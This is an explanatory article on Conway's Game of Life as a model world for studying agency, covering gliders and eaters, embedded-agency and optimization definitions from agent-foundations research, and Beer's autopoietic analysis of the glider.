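# Optimizers, agents and boundaries in Conway's Game of Life

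## What is the Game of Life, and why study agents in it?

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that are each on or off and all change together in discrete steps according to one local rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* made it famous in 1970. It has no players beyond the person who chooses which cells start on, and the rule determines everything afterwards. Philosophers, artificial-life researchers and theorists of agency have since used it as a miniature world in which to study what an agent is, where its boundary lies, and what it could do to the rest of its world.

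### The rule, worked by hand

Every cell has eight neighbours, four along its sides and four at its corners. The rule, as Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, set it out, has three clauses. An on cell with two or three on neighbours stays on. An on cell with any other number turns off. An off cell with exactly three on neighbours turns on. All cells change at the same instant. If s is a cell's present state (1 for on, 0 for off) and n is the number of its neighbours that are on, then

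next state = 1 if n = 3, or if n = 2 and s = 1; otherwise 0.

That is the whole physics. Conway settled on these numbers after long experiment. He wanted no starting pattern with an easy proof of unlimited growth, some patterns that seemed to grow without limit all the same, and simple patterns that would change for a long time before they died out, froze or fell into a loop. (A pattern here is any assignment of on or off to the cells of the grid, or to a finite part of it.)

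A horizontal row of three on cells, with everything around it off, becomes a column in one step. The middle cell has two on neighbours and stays on. Each end cell has only one and turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three on cells, so they turn on. Every other off cell touches at most two on cells and stays off. By the same reasoning, the column becomes a row at the next step, and the pattern, which Conway called the blinker, flips back and forth forever.

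Five cells are enough for something stranger. In the grids below, # marks an on cell.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

With rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, the on cells at row 1, column 2 and row 3, column 1 each have one on neighbour at step 0, so they turn off at step 1. The other three on cells each have two or three on neighbours and stay on. The off cells at row 2, column 1 and row 4, column 2 each touch exactly three on cells and turn on. The off cell at row 2, column 2 touches all five on cells, which is too many, and stays off.

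Each later step also turns two cells off and two on. At step 2, row 2, column 1 turns off because it has one neighbour that is on, and row 3, column 2 turns off because it has four, while row 3, column 1 and row 4, column 3 turn on. At step 3, row 2, column 3 and row 3, column 1 turn off, and row 2, column 2 and row 3, column 4 turn on. At step 4, row 2, column 2 and row 3, column 3 turn off, and row 2, column 3 and row 4, column 4 turn on. The pattern is now the same as at step 0, but one cell down and one cell to the right.

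This is the glider. Conway's group discovered it while following the debris of another five-cell pattern by hand. LifeWiki, the encyclopedia of Life enthusiasts, quotes the shout that went with the discovery: "there's a piece that's walking!" Cells cannot move, so only the arrangement of on cells travels. No cell stays on from step 0 to step 4. Of the five cells that are on at step 0, only the one at row 2, column 3 is on at step 4, and it was off at step 3.

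In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer defined a glider exactly, as a nonempty three-by-three pattern that recurs every four steps, shifted by one cell horizontally and one vertically. He checked all 2⁹ = 512 possible states of a three-by-three block and found 16 that meet this definition, one for each of the four phases in each of the four diagonal directions.

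### The other inhabitants

The blinker is an oscillator, a pattern that repeats in place, and the glider is a spaceship, a pattern that repeats in a shifted position. A still life does not change. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square. Its cells stay on because each touches the other three, and no off cell turns on because none touches more than two of them.

A more useful still life is the eater, which has seven cells:

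```
# # . .
# . # .
. . # .
. . # #
```

Bill Gosper, then at MIT, found in 1971 that certain gliders can run into this pattern and vanish while the eater returns to its original form. It recovers in four steps, according to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*. William Poundstone, quoted by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Freedom Evolves*, explains that a bridge of on cells forms between the eater and the incoming object. The bridge then dies of overcrowding and takes a piece out of both. The eater regrows its missing piece, while the remains of the glider die out. "Eater", "prey" and "repair" are the observer's words, since the rule itself involves only counts of neighbours.

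Gosper had already found the glider gun, an oscillator of period 30 that releases a new glider each cycle. It disproved Conway's conjecture that no finite pattern can grow without limit and won the $50 Conway had offered for a proof or disproof.

People design guns, but much Life research starts from a soup, a region whose cells are set on or off at random. Robert Wainwright, who edited an early newsletter on the game, filled a 120-by-120 square with 4,800 randomly placed on cells and followed it for 450 steps. Gardner reports that the density fell from one third to one sixth and that 42 short-lived gliders appeared. Left long enough, a soup typically settles into ash, a scatter of still lifes and oscillators. Some authors use the word more broadly, and *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2021) counts spaceships as ash too. Even a very small pattern can leave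 a lot of ash. The R-pentomino, the five-cell pattern whose debris contained the first glider, takes 1,103 steps to settle and leaves eight blocks, four blinkers and seven other still lifes, with six gliders moving outward. Eaters also appear in ash without being designed, and they are the thirteenth most common still life in Adam Goucher's large online census of soups.

A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so an effect can spread by at most one cell per step in any direction. If a single cell is flipped, then after t steps the board can differ only inside a square of side 2t + 1 centred on that cell. Conway called this limit the speed of light. A long diagonal line of on cells shrinks at this speed, because it loses the cell at each end at every step. Finite patterns that move into empty space are slower. Conway proved that they cannot exceed half the speed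 of light horizontally or vertically, or a quarter of it diagonally. The glider moves at the diagonal maximum, so no signal sent ahead of it through empty space along the same diagonal can outrun it.

### Agents inside their world

Most formal models of an agent begin by separating it from everything else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei's problem is to choose the action a that maximizes the score f(a). The paper calls such agents dualistic.

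Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with the exchange so far, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is a different and more powerful kind of thing than the world it acts on and could not exist inside it.

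Such models assume in advance a dividing line between agent and environment, with fixed inputs and outputs. This line is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Criticism of it predates the term "embedded agency". Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, takes the label "Cartesian dualist" from a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and observes that real agents draw their resources from their environment, which can also spy on them, manipulate them and damage them.

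Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function f to maximize, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A, then the probability of A is zero, and the usual formula for the probability of a result B given A, P(A and B) / P(A), gives 0/0. She therefore cannot use this formula to compare A with her other options.

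Demski and Garrabrant list four things that set agents like Emmy apart: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and their parts are similar to the environment's parts. A pattern in Life automatically meets three of these conditions. It has no well-defined channels, because any cell along its edge can be affected by whatever happens next to it. It is made of the same cells as its surroundings. It is also smaller than the board. A region of n cells has 2ⁿ possible states and a board of N cells has 2ᴺ, so no region smaller than the board can hold a cell-by-cell record of every state the board might be in. Patterns don't automatically meet the self-reasoning condition. A block does not reason about anything, and only a very large pattern with a computer inside it could be a candidate.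 Conway and Gosper independently showed that such computers are possible in Life.

Life is useful for studying these puzzles because they are harder to see in the real world, where people and machines come with names, skins and casings, and it is easy to take the boundary for granted. Life has none of these, so whoever defines an object there has to spell out what makes it one. When Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, tried to state exactly what a glider is, the obvious answers failed. Five positions arranged around a centre are not a glider, because the cells there may be off. Five on cells in those positions are only a snapshot, and a glider lasts. The definition needs a succession of snapshots in which the rule turns each into the next and the shapes recur.

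In the Game of Life, disagreements about agency also can't be blamed on chance or ignorance of the physics. A soup is random only in its first state, and from then on each board has exactly one successor, so randomness can't explain a pattern's apparent freedom. Two people can know the state of every cell at every step and still disagree about whether the eater "defends itself", so their dispute must be about the concept. The rule alone also doesn't tell them what a glider would have done in another situation, because no other situation occurred. They have to specify a different board by choosing which cells to change and which to hold fixed as "the glider". A model with a Cartesian boundary fixes that choice before the analysis begins.

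### Three questions asked of one grid

The idea that Life might contain agents is almost as old as the game. Conway wrote that "intelligent self-reproducing animals" would probably come to live in parts of a random board if it were large enough and ran for long enough. Gardner, who reported the remark, preferred "possible" to "probable". Researchers began sustained work using the game to study what agents are only later, from three directions.

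Dennett came to the Game of Life from the philosophy of mind. Philosophers were divided over whether beliefs really exist or are a convenient fiction that neuroscience will discard. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approached the dispute through simpler cases, asking when the elements of a pattern are real and not merely apparent. One case was Life, which can be described at the level of cells or at the level of gliders and eaters. Dennett returned to the game in the early 2000s in *Freedom Evolves*, this time to ask what it would mean to avoid something in a world with only one possible future. Many people hear "determined" as "inevitable", or unavoidable, and Dennett told the American magazine Reason that the book's purpose was to break that habit.

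Beer's question came from biology. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are, in essence, systems that produce themselves, a property they named autopoiesis. Researchers had built computer models to show that autopoiesis could arise, but few had analysed such a model mathematically. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer (2004) used the glider as a test case, asking whether it can be described as a thing that maintains itself and what that description would imply about how it interacts with its surroundings. The 2014 paper examines which disturbances a glider can undergo and remain a glider. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer later studied how the density of gliders changes over time on a board that starts in a random state, and Gaul (2025) has extended the approach to a broader family of automata.

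The third group works on agent foundations, the attempt to define agents, goals and optimization precisely, usually motivated by AI safety. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a general account of optimizing systems, meant to cover everything from a ball rolling into a valley to a robot. In 2021 Flint asked whether a designer who sets every cell in one small region of an enormous Life board, with the rest starting at random, can determine with reasonable accuracy what the whole board looks like in the end. The same year Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar took up Flint's earlier account. They expected that nobody would be able to keep highly capable AI systems behind a Cartesian boundary, so they wanted definitions that did not depend on one. They asked what it means for a pattern to reach a target in spite of its surroundings, on a grid where agent and environment are both just patterns.

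## Which patterns count as optimizers?

Flint (2020) defines optimization by the behaviour of a whole physical system, rather than starting from agents. The system might be a building site sealed in a chamber with its workers and materials. A system is optimizing if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way.

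One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by lowering the value of (x² − 2)². It repeatedly replaces its current estimate x with x − 4ax(x² − 2), where a is a small step size. With a = 0.05 and a first guess of 1, the next estimates are 1.2 and about 1.33. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.7 during the run, the next value is about 1.40, and the program still ends at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were overwritten like this. The basin of attraction, the set of estimates from which the program reaches √2, is easy to misjudge. Flint includes every number the variable can hold, but a negative number sends the program to −√2, and an estimate of exactly zero never moves.

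A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes and after any shove that leaves it in the valley. A satellite is not, because it stays in whatever new orbit it is pushed into. A bottle cap, a test case from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, also fails the test. It keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back a molecule that is already outside, so its basin is no larger than its target. One reader objected that the test would also exclude a very capable machine whose only goal was to keep a chess set in its present position.

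Flint grades optimizing systems on three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be, before it misses its target. Duality is how clearly the system divides into an engine and an object that the engine works on. A robot carrying a vase divides more clearly than a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits of memory can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll to another spot.

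### The same pattern in different surroundings

Robustness is a claim about what would happen on other boards, so someone has to specify them. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, do it with an operation they call instantiation, which puts a pattern p into a context c. Both are assignments of on or off to the whole grid, and p has only finitely many on cells. A third pattern, the mask m, marks the cells where p replaces the context:

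c(p) at cell (i, j) = p(i, j) if m is on at (i, j); otherwise c(i, j).

By default, the mask of a pattern p consists of its on cells and all their neighbours. The seven-cell eater's mask has 28 cells, seven on and 21 off. The off cells keep the context from starting with an on cell right next to the eater.

A property is a set of boards that serves as the target. A run achieves a property if it enters the set at some step, and fixes the property if it stays in the set from some step onward. For example, a blinker repeatedly achieves the set containing only its horizontal form but never fixes it. Achieving and fixing are equivalent for stable properties, which are sets that a run never leaves once it enters. Any property becomes stable if you add all the later states of its members.

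Krakovna and Kumar use these terms to define robustness. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P. The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest such set of contexts. Holding C fixed and finding the smallest P for which p is robust gives a minimal property, which they compare to the goal a system appears to have, judging by its behaviour. A pattern looks more like an optimizer as C grows and P shrinks.

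### The eater, worked in full

An eater and an approaching glider illustrate what the definition requires. The glider enters from the upper left, moving down and to the right.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
..#.....   .#......   ..#.....   ........   ........
#.#.....   ..##....   ...#....   ..#.....   ........
.##.....   .###....   .#......   ........   ........
....##..   ...###..   .....#..   ....##..   ....##..
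....#.#.   ....#.#.   ...##.#.   ....#.#.   ....#.#.
......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.   ......#.
......##   ......##   ......##   ......##   ......##
```

At step 1, the fourth cells of rows 3 and 4 turn on. Both would have stayed off if the glider had been alone. The upper one touches two glider cells and the eater's corner, and the lower one touches one glider cell and two eater cells. These two cells are the bridge that Poundstone described. Both now have more than three on neighbours, as does the eater's corner, so all three turn off at step 2. At the same step, a new cell turns on to the lower left of the missing corner. The corner then has exactly three on neighbours and turns back on at step 3. Only three scattered cells of the glider are left, and they die and produce a single new cell, which also dies.

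Let P contain one board, which has an eater and nothing else. The eater is a still life, so P is stable. Let C contain every context with a single glider further back on this diagonal. The eater is robust for P within C, and C is infinite.

Those contexts are less varied than they sound, because they are all stages of one long approach. Every run passes through the board at step 0, so every run also achieves the property whose only member is that board. If we only count members, this property is as good a "goal" for the eater as the clean board at step 4. Restricting the definition to stable properties removes the oddity, because a stable property that contains the step-0 board must also contain the four boards that follow it, which gives it five members instead of one.

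A small change of context can make the eater fail. If the glider travels on the next diagonal, one column to the right, the two patterns destroy each other, and the board is empty nine steps after the glider's front row is first two rows above the eater's top row. If C includes both diagonals, the smallest stable property has two members, the eater alone and the empty board. A glider on a distant diagonal misses the eater and keeps moving forever, so that run never reaches either member.

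The first version of Krakovna and Kumar's post said that the eater was robust against spaceships travelling towards it in general. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that it holds only for gliders on a particular diagonal. The same reader noted that the eater's basin also includes contexts it has no effect on, since many patterns die out on their own. Life enthusiasts have found sturdier designs, such as eater 2, which absorbs gliders on four adjacent diagonals. Even so, Krakovna and Kumar's comparison of an eater to a ball in a valley overstates the eater's robustness, because the ball can start anywhere on the slopes and still reach the bottom.

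### Blocks, gliders, guns and computers

They liken the block to the bottle cap, since it stays in place and brings about nothing more specific than its own existence. The block can recover from losing any one of its four cells, because the gap has three on neighbours and fills at the next step. Adding a nearby cell, however, can change the block into something else. In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) studied a version of Life in which any cell may flip at random, so rarely that patterns settle before the next flip. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas count 28 single-cell flips that change a block into something else, at the 12 cells that touch the block and 16 of the 20 in the ring outside them. Four of the 28 leave a boat, a five-cell still life, and eight leave a six-cell one called a beehive.

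The glider corresponds to the satellite in the comparison, because a collision can redirect it and nothing returns it to its old course. Its count in the flipping game, averaged over its phases, is 32. Krakovna and Kumar's only counterpart to the robot that helps a ball over obstacles is a hypothetical "mobile eater" that would move around the board looking for patterns to consume.

A pattern p is retargetable for a set G of properties if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every property in G, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that property within C. Two examples are the glider gun and the Turing machine, a general-purpose computer built from Life cells. For the gun, G has four properties, one for each quadrant of the board it might fire into, and the small change is a rotation. For the computer, G has one property for each possible input, and the small change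 is to write that input on the tape. In both cases, C consists of still lifes that don't interfere.

Under that last condition, no context in C ever touches the pattern, so the gun is robust only in the sense that nothing disturbs it. A single glider satisfies the definition equally well if one turns it to face another quadrant. The computer has a far wider range of targets, and writing an input is a small change by every measure considered, but it is no more robust. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which builds puzzles for AI agents on Life's rule, describes such machines as fragile and extremely unlikely to arise from a random start.

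### The empty board, and the problem of size

Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system. One or two on cells placed anywhere on it die at the next step, because no off cell can have three on neighbours and no on cell can have two. But these cells also die if they are placed far from a block, a gun or any other finite pattern, and they leave that pattern unchanged. By this reasoning every finite pattern is an optimizing system, so they withdrew the example as uninteresting.

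A reader defended the original verdict with the example of two planets 20 light-years away that will collide whatever people on Earth do. One could say that the universe then contains two optimizing systems with no causal contact. On this view, the vanishing specks and the eater are also two systems and should be analysed separately. That works while they are far apart, but it doesn't cover a speck close enough to touch the eater, which is the case a theory of robustness needs to handle.

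Flint's definition has the same weakness. Another reader observed that adding dummy variables that reset to zero at every step enlarges any system's basin. Empty space in Life already provides such variables. As more are added, the basin grows without limit while the target stays the same size, so the system appears to be an increasingly powerful optimizer.

The definitions are also loose about targets. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe anything with outputs as goal-directed. On such a description, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. In Life, one can run any pattern in any set of contexts and collect one board from each run, and the pattern is robust for that collection. Only the size of the collection can disqualify the pattern as an optimizer, so the definitions depend on a measure of size.

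Krakovna and Kumar leave that measure open. Counting members is the obvious choice, but on an infinite board it gives the same size for gliders on one diagonal as for gliders on two, because both sets of contexts are infinite and have the same cardinality. They also consider the average number of on cells, the smallest rectangle that encloses them, and the length of the shortest program that generates the set. One reader proposed measuring a context by the smallest number of cells that must be turned on in an empty board for the board to evolve into that context. This has the advantage of using Life's own rule but, as the reader admitted, it fails for infinite contexts.

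### Measures of optimization

A different approach asks how improbable the result is. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed this in 2008, and Alex Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, develops it for systems with deterministic rules. One ranks all the states from worst to best and gives each a prior probability. The absolute optimization of a state x is then

Ω(x) = −log₂ (probability of a state ranked at least as high as x).

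If every state of a 100-cell patch is equally likely, a state ranked above all the others has 100 bits of optimization, and one in the middle of the ranking has one bit. The ranking doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences.

A companion draft subtracts the first state's score from a later state's score, then subtracts the average gain over a comparison set of starting states. If the comparison set contains specks that all die, a speck that dies and leaves an empty board gains no more than the average and scores about zero. The analyst still has to choose the ranking, the prior and the comparison set, and Altair grants that there is not always an objective way to choose them.

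Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) asks whether optimization could have a universal unit, as information has the bit. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, lists six reasonable conditions for a measure, including that it should vary continuously, not depend on the scale chosen for utility, and be positive exactly when expected utility rises. It proves that only expected utility itself, with some choice of zero and scale, can meet all six, so such a measure adds nothing new. Scott Garrabrant's alternative gives up one condition. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default course of events that would have achieved a result at least as good, so wasted effort doesn't raise the score.

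These later measures would be hard to apply to an eater because they assume an agent that chooses among actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption. It gives algorithms for computing how goal-directed a system is in causal models and in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of a decision-maker. Someone would first have to specify which of the eater's cells are its decisions, which raises the boundary problem again.

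Some authors doubt that any measure of this kind captures agency. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and proposes testing whether a system would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. An eater fails this test because its seven cells would be the same whatever effects collisions had. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can return to a state that keeps it viable without any inner organization that anticipates what is coming, and it reserves agency in the strong sense for systems that have such organization. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, uses "optimizing system" for the whole and "optimizer" for a region of it to which one can attribute the effect.

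### Disturbances from inside and outside

A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. In a deterministic system, a disturbance replaces one state with another. If the new state lies in the basin, the system reaches the target by the definition of a basin. If it doesn't, the system misses the target, whether or not the definition includes those words. Without them, the definition describes what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, as Flint acknowledged. The objection is logically right, but robustness can still be a useful measurement, because two basins of equal size can differ in how close their typical states lie to the edge.

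Krakovna and Kumar avoid the redundancy by not adding disturbances during the run. A context can contain a glider that will hit the pattern after k steps, so the disturbance is part of the starting board and arrives by the ordinary rule. They call this an embedded perturbation. The choice suits a theory of embedded agents, because nothing outside such a world can act on it. But it also obscures the only repair a block can make, which is to restore one missing cell. The mask always puts down a complete pattern, so no context can begin with a block that lacks a cell, and the repair occurs only if a collision removes exactly one cell.

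External flips expose such powers, and the possible flips are easy to list. Altair's companion draft proposes flipping each cell in turn on a board with a glider gun, running each resulting board for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders. The draft predicts that most flips will either make no difference or reduce the count to about zero. The cells whose flips ruin the output would then show where the optimizer is. The draft reports no results from this experiment, and it notes a complication. Flips in blank space could create something that later flies into the gun and wrecks it, even though nobody would call that space part of the gun.

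To pass the strictest external test, a pattern must recover from any single flip, on or near it. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas call such a pattern immortal. On boards that wrap around at the edges, from five by five to ten by ten cells, they followed every pattern that successive flips can produce from a block. Apart from the empty board, they found no immortal pattern or group of patterns. The question remains open for larger boards, and they call the existence of an immortal pattern the foremost challenge of their version of the game.

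### Can a pattern be both robust and retargetable?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change gives a pattern a new target, the pattern's context may cause that change by accident. Their example is the Turing machine. Someone can redirect it by altering its input, but a stray glider that hits the tape can also redirect it. Similarly, a thermostat's owner can change its target by turning the dial, but a fault that makes the sensor read low will also overheat the room.

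Part of this follows from the definitions. Let p₁ and p₂ be two versions of a pattern, robust within the same contexts C for stable targets P₁ and P₂ that have no board in common. Suppose some context in C turned p₁ into p₂, in surroundings that also belong to C. Because both versions are robust, the run would eventually have to stay in both P₁ and P₂. No board belongs to both targets, so C contains no such context.

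If p₁ and p₂ differ in k cells, then p₁ cannot hold its target against every external flip of k cells, since one of those disturbances turns p₁ into p₂.

The argument sets a limit but doesn't show that it is restrictive. A computer whose tape no glider in C could reach would satisfy both definitions. It would need far stronger defences than an eater has, and the question of how hard these are to build on a random board is close to the control question. Nobody appears to have published a general theorem on the trade-off between the two quantities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has the closest title. It shows that decision procedures whose choices can be changed by rearranging their parameters favour the larger group of options for most settings, but it doesn't address robustness to surroundings.

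Some experimental evidence comes from Lenia, a relative of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1 and rounded "creatures" keep their shape as they glide. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) blocked a three-by-three patch of cells from view at each point of a creature's body in turn. They recorded whether the creature recovered and how far it turned. Large turns occurred only during long recoveries that badly distorted the creature, and the points that produced them were next to points where the same disturbance was fatal or beyond recovery. They conclude that the capacity to navigate and fragility go together.

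Comparing creatures gives mixed evidence for the suspected conflict between being hard to destroy and being easy to turn. One creature that no patch could kill turned only weakly, as the conflict would predict. But the Orbium, which survived longest on average among larger blocked regions, could turn almost completely around, and it kept its form by changing its heading.

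## Does a glider maintain itself?

Krakovna and Kumar's definitions start from a pattern that somebody has already picked out. The analyst draws a mask around an eater and then works out which targets it reaches. Maturana and Varela asked what makes a living thing a single thing in the first place, and answered that its parts produce one another. If a glider fits their account, its extent and the point at which it dies should follow from how it works, without anyone supplying a mask.

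### Self-production and a self-made boundary

An autopoietic system is a network of processes that meets two conditions, which Beer calls self-production and self-individuation. In self-production, the processes make components whose interactions keep the network running. In self-individuation, the system builds and maintains its own boundary as an essential part of its operation. The standard example is a living cell. Its reactions make the enzymes that its other reactions need and the membrane that holds the cell's contents together.

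The definition leaves out reproduction and evolution, which many definitions of life include. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, defends the omission by arguing that an individual must exist before anything can copy or select it. A mule, for example, is alive even though it cannot reproduce.

Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that must hold for the system to be the kind of thing it is. The structure is the actual parts, with all their relations, at a given moment. A cell replaces its molecules throughout its life, so its structure changes while its organization persists. A glider is similar on a small scale, since its shape keeps recurring although no cell stays on for more than four steps in a row.

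### From a rule to a network of reactions

Beer treats Life's rule as a physics and builds a chemistry on top of it, in which on cells and off cells are two kinds of molecule. A process, the counterpart of a chemical reaction, takes the nine cells of a three-by-three block as its ingredients and produces one product, the state of the centre cell at the next step. Production turns the centre cell on, and destruction turns it off. One kind of maintenance keeps an on cell on, and another keeps an off cell off.

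Beer then had to decide which cells belong to the glider. The five on cells don't enclose anything, so they can't form a boundary by themselves. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer therefore also included all 17 neighbouring off cells, for a total of 22. In the grids below, # marks an on cell, o an off cell that belongs to the glider, and a dot a cell outside it.

```
          step 0        step 1
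          (wedge)       (rocket)
column    0 1 2 3 4     0 1 2 3 4
row 0     . o o o .     . . . . .
row 1     . o # o o     o o o o o
row 2     o o o # o     o # o # o
row 3     o # # # o     o o # # o
row 4     o o o o o     . o # o o
row 5     . . . . .     . o o o .
```

Beer calls the glider's two forms the wedge and the rocket, and they alternate as it travels. Each form has a left-handed and a right-handed version and can face four ways, which gives the 16 configurations (2 × 2 × 4) that Beer found by checking every three-by-three block. In autopoietic terms, these are 16 structures with one organization.

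At each step in empty space, the glider's 22 cells are the centres of 22 processes: two productions, two destructions, three that keep an on cell on and 15 that keep an off cell off. One process enables another when its product is an ingredient of the other at the next step. One line of production shows how the network closes on itself. The top on cell of the wedge, at row 1, column 2, is one of exactly three on neighbours that turn on row 2, column 1 at step 1. That cell helps turn on row 3, column 1 at step 2, which helps turn on row 2, column 2 at step 3, which helps turn on row 2, column 3 at step 4. This last cell is the top of the wedge again, one row down and one column to the right. Every cell in the chain is on for a single step, and each would have stayed off without the one before it.

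A network traced in this way describes a glider alone on an empty board. On any other board, the cells along the glider's edge may have neighbours whose states depend on what is nearby. Beer handles this with partial processes, in which some ingredients are marked as unknown. For example, consider the cell at row 4, column 2 in the wedge above. Three of its neighbours inside the glider are on, and three other neighbours lie outside the glider, in row 5. If all three outside cells are off, the process is a production, but if any of them is on, the cell has more than three neighbours on and stays off.

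Beer replaced the edge processes with partial ones and traced what follows in different surroundings. In 2024, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul published the complete result, the generalized organization of the glider, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. It has 352 processes, 22 for each of the 16 configurations, and 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two of the processes have incoming links but no outgoing ones. They produce boundary cells that the glider leaves behind, so they lie outside the closed part of the network. Beer and colleagues compare these cells to waste.

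### What can happen to a glider

The network records which processes enable which, but does not directly record where they are. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, though, so the processes can be fitted together where they overlap. An algorithm that does this recovers 16 arrangements, one for each configuration of the glider. Three more steps produce what Beer calls the interaction graph. First, all links between the same two arrangements get one colour, with matching colours for transitions that are rotations or reflections of each other. Each arrangement of processes is then replaced by the on and off cells that set it going. Finally, each bundle of links is collapsed into a single arrow from one glider configuration to the next.

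The graph has 16 nodes and six colours of arrow. It is identical to one Beer found earlier by brute force, placing each form of the glider in every possible ring of 24 surrounding cells and running the rule for one step. The match shows that the derivation works, but it isn't separate evidence that gliders are autopoietic, because the generalized network was drawn up by tracing how a glider's processes turn out in different surroundings.

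The graph describes the glider's cognitive domain, Maturana and Varela's term for all the interactions an individual can take part in without ceasing to exist. Beer's colour names for the six classes of survivable disturbance are arbitrary.

| Class | Acts on | Next form | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | wedge | the usual rocket | unchanged |
| Blue | wedge | the wedge normally due two steps later | unchanged |
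| Brown | wedge | a rocket of opposite handedness | reversed |
| Orange | wedge | a rocket of the same handedness | reversed |
| Gray | rocket | the usual wedge | unchanged |
| Green | rocket | another rocket | turned by 90 degrees |

In black and gray disturbances, the glider does what it would have done in empty space. The great majority of surroundings destroy it. Every class that changes the glider without destroying it needs at least two separate groups of on cells nearby. A second glider can touch the first in only one place, so two gliders on an otherwise empty board can destroy each other or pass without effect, but neither can turn the other.

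An experimenter who was free to choose the disturbances could steer a glider from any configuration to any other in at most four steps. A wedge has four survivable outcomes, three rockets and one wedge. A rocket has two, one rocket and one wedge. A glider that starts as a wedge therefore has 208 possible five-step histories.

A glider's surroundings can't change arbitrarily, because they obey the same rule as the glider, and the glider changes them as it passes. Maturana and Varela call this mutual shaping structural coupling. Beer measured its effect by setting the 24 cells around a wedge once, leaving the rest of the board empty and letting everything run. Only five of the 208 histories then occurred, and every disturbance in them after the second step was of the kind that has no effect. The class of the first disturbance doesn't determine how long a wedge survives. In three of Beer's examples,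 a wedge starts with a brown disturbance and survives for one step, three steps or forever, depending on how the nearby cells develop.

In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer extended this to complete boards small enough to analyse exhaustively. The environment has its own interaction graph, which shows how it responds to the glider. Each graph limits the possible paths through the other, and together they determine every history a glider can have on that board. Each history is also a path through the graph of all the board's states, so the glider-level and cell-level descriptions can be checked against each other. The cognitive domain alone overstates what can happen to a glider, because it includes sequences of disturbances that no environment would produce.

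### Blocks, blinkers and guns

People were arguing about whether such patterns are autopoietic a decade before Beer's first paper on the subject. In an email forum on autopoiesis, Barry McMullin of Dublin City University asked whether the block, the blinker and the glider qualified. The Observer (1993) printed the replies. Conor Doherty accepted the blinker and the glider, "informatically", but not the block, which he said had no equivalent of metabolism and was "more like a rock". The forum's editor, Randy Whitaker, rejected all three because the underlying computer, rather than the pattern, reproduces the components. Hans-Erik Nissen quoted a 1979 passage in which Varela distinguished Life from his own grid model of autopoiesis. Varela wrote that Conway and others had studied reproduction and evolution but had taken for granted the identity of the things that reproduce.

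Varela's remark is about the questions that people had asked about Life, and Beer has since asked the other question. Whitaker's objection is much weaker if Life's rule counts as physics, because a bacterium doesn't supply the laws of chemistry either.

Doherty's line between the block and the blinker is harder to defend. A rock stays as it is when nothing happens to it, but no cell in Life persists by default. The rule recomputes every cell at each step, and an on cell with no on neighbours dies. Each cell of a block stays on only because the other three are there. Gaul describes the block as a network of four processes that keep an on cell on and 12 partial ones around the edge. Each of the 16 enables itself and all its neighbours, making 100 links. By Gaul's definitions, this is an autopoietic organization, and one of the simplest possible.

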